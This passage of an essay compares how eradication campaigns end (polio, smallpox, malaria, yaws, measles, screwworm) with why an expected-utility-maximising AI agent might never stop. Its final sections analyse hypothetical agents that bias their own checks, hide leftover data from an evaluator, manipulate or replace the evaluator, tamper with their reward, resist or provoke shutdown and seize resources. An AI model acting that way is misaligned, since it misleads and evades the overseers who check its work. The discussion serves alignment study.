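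### The programme's defence, and the cost of waiting

GPEI accepted that the measures meant to limit the risk had shortcomings, before and after the withdrawal. It attributed the outbreaks to lower immunity than it had estimated, shortages of both vaccines and poor campaigns. It defended the decision as based on the best evidence available in 2015 and said it had set up a team at the time to monitor the risks. It did not directly address the criticism that its leaders were slow to recognise the failure.

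The defence has some merit because keeping the old vaccine would also have paralysed children. Molodecky and Sutter estimated that it paralysed 200 to 400 recipients and contacts a year. If type 2 caused 38% of these cases, it paralysed about 75 to 150 people a year, or 600 to 1,200 over eight years. Vaccine-derived outbreaks at the earlier rate of about 50 cases a year would have added another 400. Keeping the vaccine would therefore have caused perhaps 1,000 to 1,600 cases, compared with more than 3,300 after the withdrawal.

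This comparison is rough because outbreaks might have become more common anyway as countries held fewer preventive campaigns, and the vaccine would still have been in use at the end of the eight years. The draft annex also cites a modelling study for the claim that the injected vaccine, introduced as a safeguard for the withdrawal, had saved more than 50,000 children from paralysis. Still, the comparison suggests that withdrawal as carried out did more harm than delay would have over those eight years, though it doesn't show that a better-prepared withdrawal would have failed.

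### Conditions for ending all oral vaccination

The remaining types, 1 and 3, will also have to be withdrawn from the oral vaccine eventually. The stakes are higher because type 1 infection is about ten times as likely to cause paralysis as type 2 infection.

Molodecky and Sutter proposed that the next withdrawal should wait until the global commission has confirmed the end of wild virus and no vaccine-derived virus of any type is circulating persistently. They also want the programme to prove beforehand that it can end outbreaks quickly. WHO's vaccine advisers have since endorsed three triggers, which the Global Polio Eradication Initiative lists:

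- certified eradication of wild type 1 virus;
- certified elimination of vaccine-derived type 2 virus;
- no vaccine-derived type 1 or 3 outbreak lasting more than six months during the 24 months before the decision.

Molodecky and Sutter also recommended that the programme decide in advance what would count as success or failure and what it would do if the withdrawal failed. It would review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years. A separate group would prepare an alternative plan. Manufacturers would continue to make outbreak vaccine for more than five years, and the period would restart after each outbreak. These measures would have addressed two of the main faults of the 2016 withdrawal: nobody had to decide whether it had failed, and it was difficult to reverse.

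One proposal is to withdraw the oral vaccine region by region, starting with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, then moving to South-East Asia, and ending with the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. The programme could then learn from the easier regions before it took larger risks. However, vaccine virus could travel from regions still using the vaccine to those that had stopped, which is why the 2016 withdrawal was synchronised. Starting where vaccination is strong reduces this danger, but doesn't remove it for poorly vaccinated communities in those regions.

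Planners currently assume that oral vaccination will end in 2031, after preparatory campaigns in 46 countries from 2028. That date depends on the triggers being met and now looks optimistic. Even if wild transmission ended in December 2027, the usual three-year wait would delay certification until the end of 2030. The preparatory campaigns would also have to begin long before anyone knew whether the triggers would be met.

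Recent case numbers are mixed. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) reported 95 vaccine-derived cases of all types by 29 July 2026, compared with 96 a year earlier. Of these, 65 were type 2 and eight were type 3, which leaves 22 of type 1, up from three in all of 2025. In August 2026 five African countries officially ended their outbreaks, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026).

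In the Congo, by contrast, cases have risen. In November 2025 the programme named it among the places with the most notable progress against type 2, but by 23 September 2026 it had 55 cases for the year, up from seven in all of 2025, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026).

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

A campaign can also cause harm by removing something that was limiting another problem. Feral cats on Macquarie Island, an Australian island in the Southern Ocean, killed seabirds, and conservation staff removed the last cats in about 2000. The island's rabbits, which the cats had also eaten, then multiplied to roughly 130,000 by 2006 and stripped many slopes of vegetation.

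In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the removal of the cats. They estimated that further conservation work would cost more than 24 million Australian dollars. John Dowding and colleagues disputed this in the same journal that year. They pointed out that rabbits had been about as numerous in the 1970s, when the island still had cats. They argued that the myxoma virus, which staff introduced in 1978, had been the main control on the rabbits and had since become less effective. Bergstrom and colleagues replied and defended their conclusion.

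Both explanations could be partly right. Cats may have had little effect on the rabbit population when it was very large, but slowed its recovery once the virus had reduced it. With only one island and several changes at once, it is hard to tell how large each effect was. Either way, staff had achieved the goal of removing the cats while the island's vegetation was getting worse. Managers then ran a second campaign against rabbits, rats and mice together, and Australian authorities declared the island free of all three in 2014.

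### Including the campaign's own effects in the end state

GPEI revised its strategy in 2022 to aim at eliminating vaccine-derived type 2 virus as well as eradicating wild virus, according to its *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026). In November 2025 the global commission acknowledged that vaccine-derived viruses had in effect replaced wild ones in Africa.

An end state therefore has to account for everything the campaign itself has added, such as vaccine virus, unused vials or, in malaria control, insecticide-resistant mosquitoes. It also has to account for any harm that the original target was holding back, as the cats may have held back the rabbits. Campaign staff can list what they add, which makes it easier to search for later. Indirect effects are harder to find because people may not know where to look, so the campaign also needs a review after the main work ends and a way to reverse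 that work.

An AI agent can add to the problem it is trying to remove, as the outbreak vaccine did. Suppose an agent searching for a leaked password saves every matching line to a log file. Each successful search then makes a new copy of the password. If the agent excludes its own logs from later searches, it will eventually find no matches even though the logs still expose the password. The agent should stop recording the password, delete the copies it has made, and include its own files in the final check.

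## After the declaration: remaining stocks, resurgence and reopening the work

When the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, it also endorsed 19 recommendations for the years that followed. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the 1988 history, describes how WHO carried them out. The first two were to end routine vaccination and stop requiring vaccination certificates from travellers. Most of the others were to continue work such as maintaining a vaccine reserve, investigating rumours of smallpox, inspecting laboratories and monitoring monkeypox, a related disease. Six members of the commission that had certified eradication formed a committee to oversee the work. WHO's smallpox unit stayed open with three medical officers, later two.

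### Ending vaccination and keeping a reserve

At the end of 1980, 52 of WHO's 156 member states still vaccinated routinely. By the end of 1983 only Albania and France did, and both stopped in 1984. Some local clinics carried on because nobody had told them to stop. With smallpox gone, continued use of the vaccine injured people without any offsetting benefit. In the United States, doctors used it to treat herpes, a doubtful treatment that caused a few severe complications before the manufacturer agreed to restrict supply. Many armies went on vaccinating for political reasons, and new recruits sometimes infected people at home with the vaccine virus.

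The reserve made it easier for governments to give up vaccination and vaccine production. WHO was to store enough vaccine for 200 million people, in two countries in case one depot failed. The New Delhi depot failed when its temperature swung between −10 and +10 °C instead of staying at −20 °C, and heavy rain flooded it. The vaccine survived, and WHO moved it to Geneva in 1984. Japan and the United States would not take a second depot, because the vaccine came from calf skin and might have carried foot-and-mouth disease. WHO settled for dividing the stock between two Swiss cities, Geneva and Lausanne, which are 60 kilometres apart.

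By the end of 1985 the reserve could have vaccinated about 300 million people. Storage cost 21,000 US dollars a year and testing another 3,000, or 80 dollars a year in total for every million people. The testing was worth the money because it found six batches that had lost strength. In March 1986 the committee nevertheless advised WHO that it no longer needed a global reserve. Some governments later reversed their own decisions. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States ordered enough new vaccine for its whole population.

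### 131 false alarms

Between 1980 and 1986 WHO's headquarters received 131 reports of suspected smallpox. Investigators traced 54 to chickenpox, 19 to measles, 16 to skin diseases and 42 to mistaken news stories. In 1984, for instance, *Newsweek* listed smallpox among the diseases of the Ethiopian famine, but the disease was measles. National authorities handled most rumours themselves, and India alone investigated about 2,000 between 1980 and 1984.

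Some health officials who doubted that smallpox was gone wanted to start vaccinating whenever someone reported a suspected case. WHO advised against vaccination until a physician with long experience of smallpox had examined the patient and a laboratory had found poxvirus particles. No case ever met that standard. Vaccinating after every report would have meant restarting dozens of times because of chickenpox, with a vaccine that occasionally killed people. But WHO's rule was only safe if the tests were fast. Headquarters had an answer within two months for about 70% of the reports, but some took six to nine months, long enough for a real outbreak to spread widely.

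### Birmingham and the remaining virus

The last people to catch smallpox were infected ten months after the last natural case. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked above a laboratory that held the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease and recovered. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, but a later court case left in doubt how it reached her. The laboratory was due to end its smallpox work at the end of that year.

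WHO was already trying to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus, and the Birmingham outbreak gave the other laboratories a strong reason to cooperate. The number fell from 75 in 1975 to seven in December 1979 and four at the end of 1981. South Africa kept its stock until December 1983 because its government, then politically isolated, feared that it could not get help diagnosing a suspected case. It destroyed the virus after a British scientist supplied harmless fragments of viral DNA for use in diagnosis. Since 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus.

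In 1986 the committee recommended destroying these stocks too. It judged that no remaining research justified keeping live virus, and that the DNA fragments were enough for diagnosis and the historical record. According to WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016), another committee, set up in 1990, was to oversee the destruction. Successive deadlines passed, the last at the end of June 1999. The World Health Assembly then allowed research to continue until 2002, when it extended the permission without setting a new date.

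Supporters of destruction argue that another laboratory accident like the one in Birmingham could start an epidemic among people without immunity, and that the risk grows as the number of vaccinated people falls. They add that two countries should not hold a virus that everyone else has given up. Supporters of retention reply that scientists need live virus to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic methods against the real disease, and that destroying the two known stocks would do nothing about hidden ones. Revelations in the 1990s that the Soviet Union had prepared smallpox as a weapon made hidden stocks a more credible worry.

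Nobody can verify that the official list of stocks is complete. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on a US government research campus in Maryland, and at least two held live virus. Advances in DNA synthesis have also weakened the case for destruction, because someone might be able to remake a destroyed virus. But these points don't show that keeping the virus is useful, so the case for keeping it has to rest on research, and regulators have since approved two drugs and a safer vaccine. The Assembly called retention temporary without saying which results would end it, so supporters can always propose another experiment.

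### Mpox after the end of vaccination

Mpox, known as monkeypox until 2022, is caused by a virus that lives in African wild animals and is closely related to the smallpox virus. Smallpox vaccine protects against both. The commission that certified eradication warned in 1980 that human cases might "show some increase as smallpox vaccination ceases and immunity wanes". WHO therefore organised surveillance in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, through 154 hospitals and clinics in areas with about five million people. It also offered 90 dollars for each reported case.

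Zaire found 39 mpox cases in 1982 and 84 in 1983, compared with a few in earlier years, mainly because more people were looking. The virus seldom passed from one person to another. In 1986 the committee concluded that mpox was not a serious public health problem and that WHO should phase out surveillance for it.

That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. But the commission had predicted a gradual increase, and the number of children who had never been vaccinated was growing every year, so a low number of cases in 1986 could not disprove the prediction. The committee could have set a date to look again, or a number of cases at which surveillance would restart.

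A 2010 study by Anne Rimoin and colleagues found that the yearly incidence of mpox in one Congolese health zone had risen from 0.7 cases per 10,000 people in the 1980s to 14.4 in 2006–07, with comparable surveillance in both periods. About 92% of the patients in their wider study had been born after smallpox vaccination officially ended. In 2022 mpox spread to around a hundred countries, and WHO declared an international emergency that July and another in August 2024.

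Lost immunity only partly explains the spread of mpox. The 2022 epidemic spread mostly through sexual contact, and the virus had been changing as it passed between people. Continuing smallpox vaccination would have injured people every year in countries that had no mpox for decades, so the later spread doesn't show that ending it was a mistake. Wealthy countries could respond quickly in 2022 because they had developed and stockpiled vaccines and drugs in case smallpox returned. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had far more experience of mpox, received its first substantial vaccine deliveries only in 2024.

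### Malaria in Sri Lanka

WHO's malaria programme planned to stop its main measure, spraying houses with DDT, before malaria had disappeared worldwide. Teams sprayed for several years, until transmission in an area had almost ended. General spraying then stopped, and health workers were to find and treat the remaining patients one at a time. The planners had good reason to hurry, because scientists had found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in Greece in 1951 and a short, intense campaign might finish before resistance spread.

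In Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, malaria fell from nearly three million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, most of them imported, and officials ended general spraying in 1964. The search for patients that was supposed to replace spraying was too weak, so cases spread unnoticed. A drought also left pools in the river beds, where the local mosquito breeds. In 1969 the country recorded more than 500,000 cases. Officials resumed spraying DDT, but it worked less well than before because mosquitoes were becoming resistant, and in the 1970s the authorities had to change to a more expensive insecticide.

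Reducing malaria to 17 cases was an achievement, but the count measured the disease only while spraying, or its after-effects, suppressed it. The mosquitoes and the climate had not changed. Sri Lanka recorded its last locally acquired case of the later campaign in 2012, and WHO certified the country in 2016. Health workers still look for malaria in travellers because the disease could spread on the island again.

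*Malaria resurgence: a systematic review and assessment of its causes*, published by Justin Cohen and colleagues in 2012, collected 75 resurgences in 61 countries since the 1930s. A resurgence could have several causes:

| Reported cause | Resurgences | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Conditions more favourable to transmission, such as weather or migration | 44 | 59% |
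| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32% |

Lack of money was the most common reason programmes weakened, in 39 of the 68 cases. Resistance was a much less frequent explanation for resurgence than reduced effort. Cohen and colleagues had to rely on the causes earlier writers had given, often after the event. They collected only resurgences, so their figures can't show how often malaria stays away after a programme stops.

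### The return of yaws

The first yaws campaign cut cases from about 50 million to 2.5 million by 1964. WHO and governments then handed the work to general health services, which were supposed to find the remaining patients. Many clinics were short of money and staff, and yaws was a low priority because it is a skin disease that seldom kills and mostly affects remote villages. By the late 1970s yaws had returned in parts of Africa and Asia. The World Health Assembly called for a renewed effort in 1978, but most of the new programmes lapsed within a few years.

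The remaining 5% of cases were harder to deal with than the first 95% because those patients lived farther from clinics and many infected people had no symptoms. As a result, the campaign handed these cases to the services least able to find them.

A trial on the Papua New Guinean island of Lihir showed how quickly yaws can return, even with a better drug. In 2013 health workers gave a single oral dose of azithromycin to most of the population, then treated patients and their contacts. Oriol Mitjà and colleagues reported in 2018 that active yaws fell from 1.8% of people to 0.1% after 18 months but was back at 0.4% after three and a half years, a rise that a study ending at 18 months would have missed. Most of the remaining disease was in people who had missed the first treatment. The researchers also found a few infections that resisted the drug.

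### Losing measles elimination

Measles elimination is a maintenance goal, and four countries in the Americas have recently lost their elimination status. Canada lost its status in November 2025, and the whole region lost its own as a result, according to PAHO's *Measles in the Americas* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on 17 November 2026.

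| Country | Measles elimination status |
|---|---|
| Venezuela and Brazil | Lost in 2018 and 2019, since regained |
| Canada | Lost in November 2025 |
| United States, Mexico, Bolivia | Lost in November 2026 |
| Other countries in the Americas | Kept |

A country loses its measles elimination status when the same strain of the virus has spread there without interruption for at least 12 months. A regional commission reviews the evidence, and PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, decides. The evidence includes genetic sequences that distinguish one long chain of infection from a series of imported ones. Barbosa said that elimination has to be maintained after it is achieved, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026).

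The United States had held measles elimination status since 2000. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) reports more than 5,400 cases and ten deaths in 2026, and a vaccination rate of 92.4% among kindergarten children. Measles spreads so easily that this rate may not be enough to stop it. If each case would infect *R* people in a population without immunity, transmission dies out only when more than 1 − 1/*R* of people are immune. For measles, *R* is usually put at 12 to 18, so the threshold is about 92–94%. PAHO asks for 95% coverage in every community, because a good national average can hide a school or a town where far fewer children are vaccinated.

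Countries can regain elimination status, as Brazil and Venezuela did. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) quotes Barbosa as saying that Canada has interrupted the outbreak that led it to lose its status. The 12-month rule determines whether a country has lost elimination, but it is far too slow to serve as an alarm because health departments have to respond to the first few cases.

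### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, including people. Female flies normally mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The United States eliminated the fly within its borders in 1966 by releasing enormous numbers of sterile males. The country and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and Colombia.

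They stopped there because the strip of land is narrow. For decades, aircraft released millions of sterile flies over it every week to keep South American flies from coming north. The United States and Panama ran the barrier together, and it depended on a single factory in Pacora, Panama. According to APHIS, the animal-health service of the US Department of Agriculture, this was the only factory of its kind in North America. An older factory in southern Mexico could produce several times as many flies, but it closed in the early 2010s, when the region no longer seemed to need it.

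The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama's detections rose from an average of 25 a year to more than 6,500, according to APHIS's *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*. The Congressional Research Service dates the fly's arrival in southern Mexico to late 2024 and the first US detection, in a Texas calf, to 3 June 2026. Researchers have proposed several causes, including problems producing and releasing the sterile flies, but have not settled on one.

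By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 screwworm-infested animals and 2,850 human cases (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The United States had confirmed 116 animal cases by 6 November, up by more than half in about a week. The official count labels 60 of them "inactive", which means only that the animal needs no further measures. Flies may remain in the surrounding area, so even if every case were inactive, that would not mean the outbreak was over.

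US cases continued to rise in November, and *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response. The shortage was predictable, because the Pacora factory could supply only a narrow strip of jungle and the infested area now stretches from Panama to the south-western United States. The flies can't be stockpiled like smallpox vaccine because they live for only a few weeks, so the only way to keep a reserve is to maintain spare factories that can start quickly.

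### What a reopening rule contains

A campaign that stops may have to restart, and it is easier to decide well in advance when it should. These cases suggest that a reopening rule needs four parts.

Reopening the work requires a signal, so someone has to specify which observation restarts it and how certain that observation must be. WHO set a strict standard for smallpox because nearly every report was false and vaccination did harm. Measures that do little harm can start on weaker evidence. A rule can therefore have several levels, such as investigation after a rumour, isolation after a probable case and vaccination after a laboratory result.

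Someone has to keep looking for cases. Sri Lanka's plan relied on finding the last malaria patients, while the yaws campaign left that job to clinics that rarely did it. The job gets harder as a disease disappears, because health workers lose interest and younger doctors have never seen a case. False alarms help keep health workers in practice. When they sent chickenpox specimens to the smallpox laboratories, they went through the same steps that a real case would require.

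Stored means of response can include vaccine, trained people or the ability to produce more vaccine. They need regular tests, as the depot in New Delhi showed, and they must still work against the problem when it returns. DDT, for example, had become less effective in Sri Lanka.

Someone needs the authority to restart the work and fund it without a long argument about whether the earlier success was real. The 2016 polio vaccine withdrawal had no such arrangement, since nobody was required to decide whether it had failed. The American response to screwworm is better prepared. APHIS's *USDA Confirms New World Screwworm in Arizona* describes steps that officials had written down beforehand: a 20-kilometre infested zone around a detection, limits on moving animals, more trapping and the release of sterile flies. These steps don't help much if there aren't enough sterile flies to release.

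The rule works only if all four parts work. If each has a 90% chance of working when needed and they fail independently, the rule has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of working. In practice the failures are probably linked, because a government that loses interest tends to cut the watchers and the reserve together.

An AI agent that has finished a task usually has none of these four arrangements. Once its loop ends, it no longer checks anything. For the leaked password, the company could set up an alert for any attempt to log in with it, name an employee to receive the alert, keep a record of where the agent searched, and authorize that employee to restart it. The agent wouldn't have to keep running. If these arrangements are reliable, the agent can also stop when it is less certain that it has finished, because a mistake would do less damage before someone corrected it.

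### The cost of staying ready

Staying ready costs money every year and usually produces nothing visible. Let *m* be the yearly cost, *q* the yearly probability that the target returns, and *D* the damage that readiness would then prevent. Keeping it is worthwhile if

*m* < *q* × *D*.

The smallpox reserve cost 24,000 dollars a year. If it would have prevented a billion dollars of damage in an outbreak, it was worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of an outbreak was above about 1 in 42,000. The screwworm barrier is much more expensive and has no planned end, because the fly still lives in South America. While the barrier works, the people who pay for it see few cases, so it can look to them like an expense to cut.

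Under the inequality, readiness can also end when *q* becomes small enough. But *q* is hard to estimate, and ending readiness would also end surveillance that the estimate partly depends on. WHO's advisers faced this problem in 1986. They were probably right that natural smallpox would not return, but at the same meeting they recommended phasing out mpox surveillance in Zaire, where the risk later grew.

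## Why an agent that maximises may never stop

An eradication campaign can stop when the remaining doubt is small enough to accept. The argument that an expected-utility maximiser would never reach that point has five premises:

1. The agent always chooses the available action with the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility depends only on the end state, for example 1 if the goal holds and 0 if it doesn't.
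3. It never gives the end state a probability of exactly 1.
4. Some available action would always make the end state more probable.
5. Acting costs the agent nothing.

If utility is 1 when the goal holds and 0 when it doesn't, the expected utility of an action is the probability that the goal holds if the agent takes it. As long as stopping leaves that probability below 1 and another action would raise it, the agent takes the other action. It then faces the same choice again.

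The premise about certainty is known as *Cromwell's rule*. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under the rule, only statements that are logically true or false should get a probability of 1 or 0. Bayes' rule doesn't allow any evidence to change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so an agent that was certain it had deleted every copy of a password would stay certain even if someone showed it a copy. Fallible evidence also cannot raise a lower probability all the way to 1.

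*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) contains a formal parallel. A gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants one that pays above a set threshold. The search settles on acceptable machines in finite time if the gambler accepts some small probability of error, but never ends if the gambler requires certainty.

### The paperclips and the broomstick

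The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone tells a very capable AI to make exactly one million paperclips, hoping that a fixed number will keep it from using up the world's resources. The AI makes them, but it may have miscounted, or its memory of making them may be false. Since it has nothing else to do, it keeps checking and builds more equipment to check with. Bostrom calls this failure "infrastructure profusion" (*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter).

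The other standard example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, used it in a 2016 Stanford talk that appears in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. In his version, the broom has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom can always make "full" slightly more probable by adding water, or by building other brooms to take over if something happens to the first.

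Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains why this goal is misleading. If the broom scored a point for every bucket, it would obviously overfill the cauldron. Here the score has a maximum, so the goal looks limited. It becomes open-ended only because the broom maximises the *expected* score, so even if the cauldron were 99.9% likely to be full, the broom would use any spare resources to raise that probability.

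An agent that never stops need not do much damage if, like a broom that checks the cauldron once an hour forever, it does very little each time. Serious damage is likely only if large efforts raise the probability of success more than small ones do, and the agent can make them.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose completing a task is worth 1,000 units to an agent, and the agent puts the probability that it has succeeded at 0.990. If a fault remains, one more check has a 10% chance of finding it, and the agent can repair whatever it finds. The check raises the probability of success by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, to 0.991, so it is worth one unit. The agent stops only if the time and resources needed for the check are worth more than that. An eradication campaign makes the same comparison before it pays for another search.

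The check's value comes entirely from the repair. If the agent could look but not repair anything, it would find nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000, and its belief would rise to about 0.991. In the remaining case it would find a fault, and its belief would fall to 0. Its average belief would still be 0.990, so the check would be worth nothing. Bostrom's agent has a reason to recount its paperclips only because it can correct the number.

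If every further check has the same independent 10% chance of catching a fault, each is worth about 90% as much as the one before.

| Cost of a check, in units | Checks before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| More than 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 44 |
| 0.000001 | 132 |
| 0 | No limit |

Together, these checks can never be worth more than ten units, the value of removing the last 1% of doubt. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a similar pattern in a model of choice under limited resources, where expected utility keeps rising with effort but by less and less. Diminishing returns alone don't stop the agent, but they mean that even a very small penalty for each check will.

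### What the cost has to include

A small penalty for electricity may not be enough, because the agent weighs only the losses included in its utility function. Suppose each check loses it 0.01 units for electricity and also does five units of damage that its designer forgot to include. The agent makes 44 checks and does 220 units of damage to remove a doubt worth at most ten units.

Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who makes this point more generally by saying that a system that optimises some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. In Yudkowsky's example, the people in the workshop would count a flood as a loss and a death as a much greater one, but the broom's utility function includes neither.

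One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimising. The bill is a good reason for the owner to switch the machine off, but the machine itself has no reason to stop unless its utility depends on the bill.

Penalising the agent for every change it makes to the world would avoid having to list each kind of damage, but Yudkowsky shows that it is hard to say what counts as a change. If the penalty depends on how many things the agent disturbs, a sufficiently knowledgeable agent will find that every action carries the same penalty, because moving any object shifts everything else very slightly through gravity. A penalty is therefore sufficient only if it covers whatever the agent could seriously damage, or if the agent's access is so limited that it can't do much damage.

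### Agents with other things to do

People usually stop checking because they have something better to do. An agent with several goals would also give something up by putting all its resources into one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection to arguments that AI systems will seek power. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for one of its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

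In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a few easily satisfied goals wouldn't make an AI content. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy but their wish to improve the world is not, so their preferences as a whole are never fully satisfied. Likewise, an AI with a single goal that it is never certain it has achieved would have a use for all remaining resources. A commenter on *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* adds that the agent needn't choose between its goals, since it could build a second agent to fortify the paperclips while it has lunch.

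Both replies work if the agent's other goals merely take up its time, but not if the extra checking would damage one of those goals, such as the welfare of the people whose resources it would use. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks are an example of the second case. The dispute is then about whether a capable AI would have such values and how strongly it would hold them. Thorstad argues that people who predict catastrophe have to show that it would lack these values or hold them too weakly.

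### Whether checks always help

An agent that has photographed its paperclips a thousand times with the same camera learns almost nothing from another photograph, because any fault in the camera would affect every picture. The agent may also be unsure about something that no photograph can settle, such as whether the user would accept these objects as paperclips. Repeating the same check can't reduce its doubt below a certain level, just as repeating the same search can't rule out a virus in places the search doesn't reach.

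However, the argument requires only that *some* action would help, and the agent could buy another camera or ask the user. A capable agent with money and internet access would have very many such options, while one with three permitted commands might soon run out. Even then, stopping would have only the same expected utility as continuing, so whether the agent stopped would depend on how its designer had told it to break ties.

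Checks can also do harm. If each check in the earlier example had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a finished result, the risk would outweigh the benefit after 66 checks, even if checking used no resources. But leaving the result alone can be risky too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose only goal is for one car to be red. It could use extra energy to make sure the car is red, then build defences so that nobody could ever repaint it. The defences make sense if the AI has a maintenance goal, to keep the car red.

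The premise about certainty is also less secure for a real program than for an ideal reasoner, because computers usually store a probability as a 64-bit number, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. In the example, the stored belief would stop changing after roughly 300 checks. This is a poor safeguard, because a program that instead stored the probability that it was wrong could keep recording smaller and smaller values. A designer could also make the agent treat 99.99% as certainty, but it might then ignore later evidence that it was wrong.

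A threshold of, say, 95% doesn't lead to the same problem again, because the agent doesn't need to be certain that it is 95% sure. A program can stop as soon as a stored number passes 0.95, without first proving that the number has done so.

### Narrow goals and deadlines

A goal can be narrow in space and time and still have no limit on effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, reserves the word "task" for goals that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, within a limited time and region. It applies this definition to a broom that has to get one cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock. No outcome scores higher than meeting that target, but the broom keeps pouring until one o'clock because each bucket slightly raises the probability of success.

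After the one o'clock deadline, nothing the broom does can change the result, so the argument that it would never stop no longer applies. But the broom could do a great deal before then, especially if it were fast, and its utility function doesn't make it switch itself off afterwards. Arbital points out that the goal doesn't even rule out destroying the world after one o'clock.

The wording of a deadline can also affect whether an agent stops. If an agent is told to bring milk within ten minutes, its success is settled once the ten minutes are up. An agent told to bring milk as soon as possible will probably bring it quickly, since any delay counts against it, but it could then go on checking for ever that it had brought the milk.

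A repeating goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips every year, might restrain the agent in another way. Seizing resources to recount this year's paperclips could provoke people into shutting down next year's production, which would be a bigger risk than a miscount. This works only while the agent thinks people could stop production, so it protects least against the most capable agents.

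Soares also warns that a system with a limited overall goal can contain parts with open-ended goals, such as a component that keeps trying to reduce memory use. A designer who checks only the main goal would miss them.

### Whether language models maximise

Today's language models don't obviously satisfy the first premise. Given a bug to fix, a model will usually change the code, run some tests and report that it has finished. It seldom uses the rest of its budget to check whether the test results were real. This looks more like *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

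Yudkowsky defends the premise for more advanced systems with an argument about consistency. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose could spend a fortune on taxis going in circles. He argues that agents without such inconsistencies will behave as if they had a utility function. Even if he is right, their utility need not depend only on the end state. An agent that checks once and then stops is consistent if its utility function subtracts a little for effort.

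Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further claim about which kinds of agent are likely to develop. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they say that planning that pushes towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little but not too much. They add in *Can we just make it lazy?* that competing companies won't want to build lazy AI. But customers pay for computing time, so companies also have a reason to train models not to waste it. Thorstad's objection to theorems that ignore designers' choices applies here, because showing that a maximiser would keep going doesn't show that developers will build one.

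*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simplified tasks from biology and economics, including some where the right amount of something is better than more of it. It reports systematic failures that resemble runaway optimisation. These results are evidence that models don't reliably satisfice, though newer models may behave differently. They are weaker evidence for the non-stopping argument, because a model can overshoot a target even when there is no uncertainty about whether it has reached it.

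The good behaviour of current models shows that an agent can be useful without maximising, but developers may not keep this property as they train models to work longer and pursue harder goals.

### Rewarding belief or approval

An agent can't directly observe that nothing remains, so a designer might instead give it a goal it can observe, such as *believing* that the work is done. The agent would no longer need certainty about the world, but it would have a reason to influence its own belief. As the earlier example showed, an unbiased check that repairs nothing leaves the belief unchanged on average, but a biased check can raise it. For example, an agent searching for a leaked password could look only in folders it had already cleaned, or alter the record of its searches. *Superintelligence 12* describes the extreme case, *wireheading*, in which an AI manipulates its own reward signal instead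 of acting in the world.

Another substitute is to have a separate evaluator declare the work done. Suppose the evaluator approves 95% of the time when the agent has searched honestly, and 99% of the time when it has moved the remaining copies into a folder that the evaluator can't open. An agent that values only approval will move the copies, while one that values their absence gains nothing by hiding them. If the agent that values only approval could also persuade, mislead or replace the evaluator, it would have a reason to do so whenever that was easier than finishing the work.

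Soares finds the same incentive in a broom with a suspend button. The broom scores for a full cauldron until someone presses the button, and for suspending itself after that. It does better by getting someone to press the button if suspension is the easier way to score, and by preventing them if filling the cauldron is easier.

Approval doesn't solve the original problem either. The agent can't be certain that the evaluator approved or won't withdraw approval later, so a maximiser might keep protecting that approval, as the other AI protected its red car.

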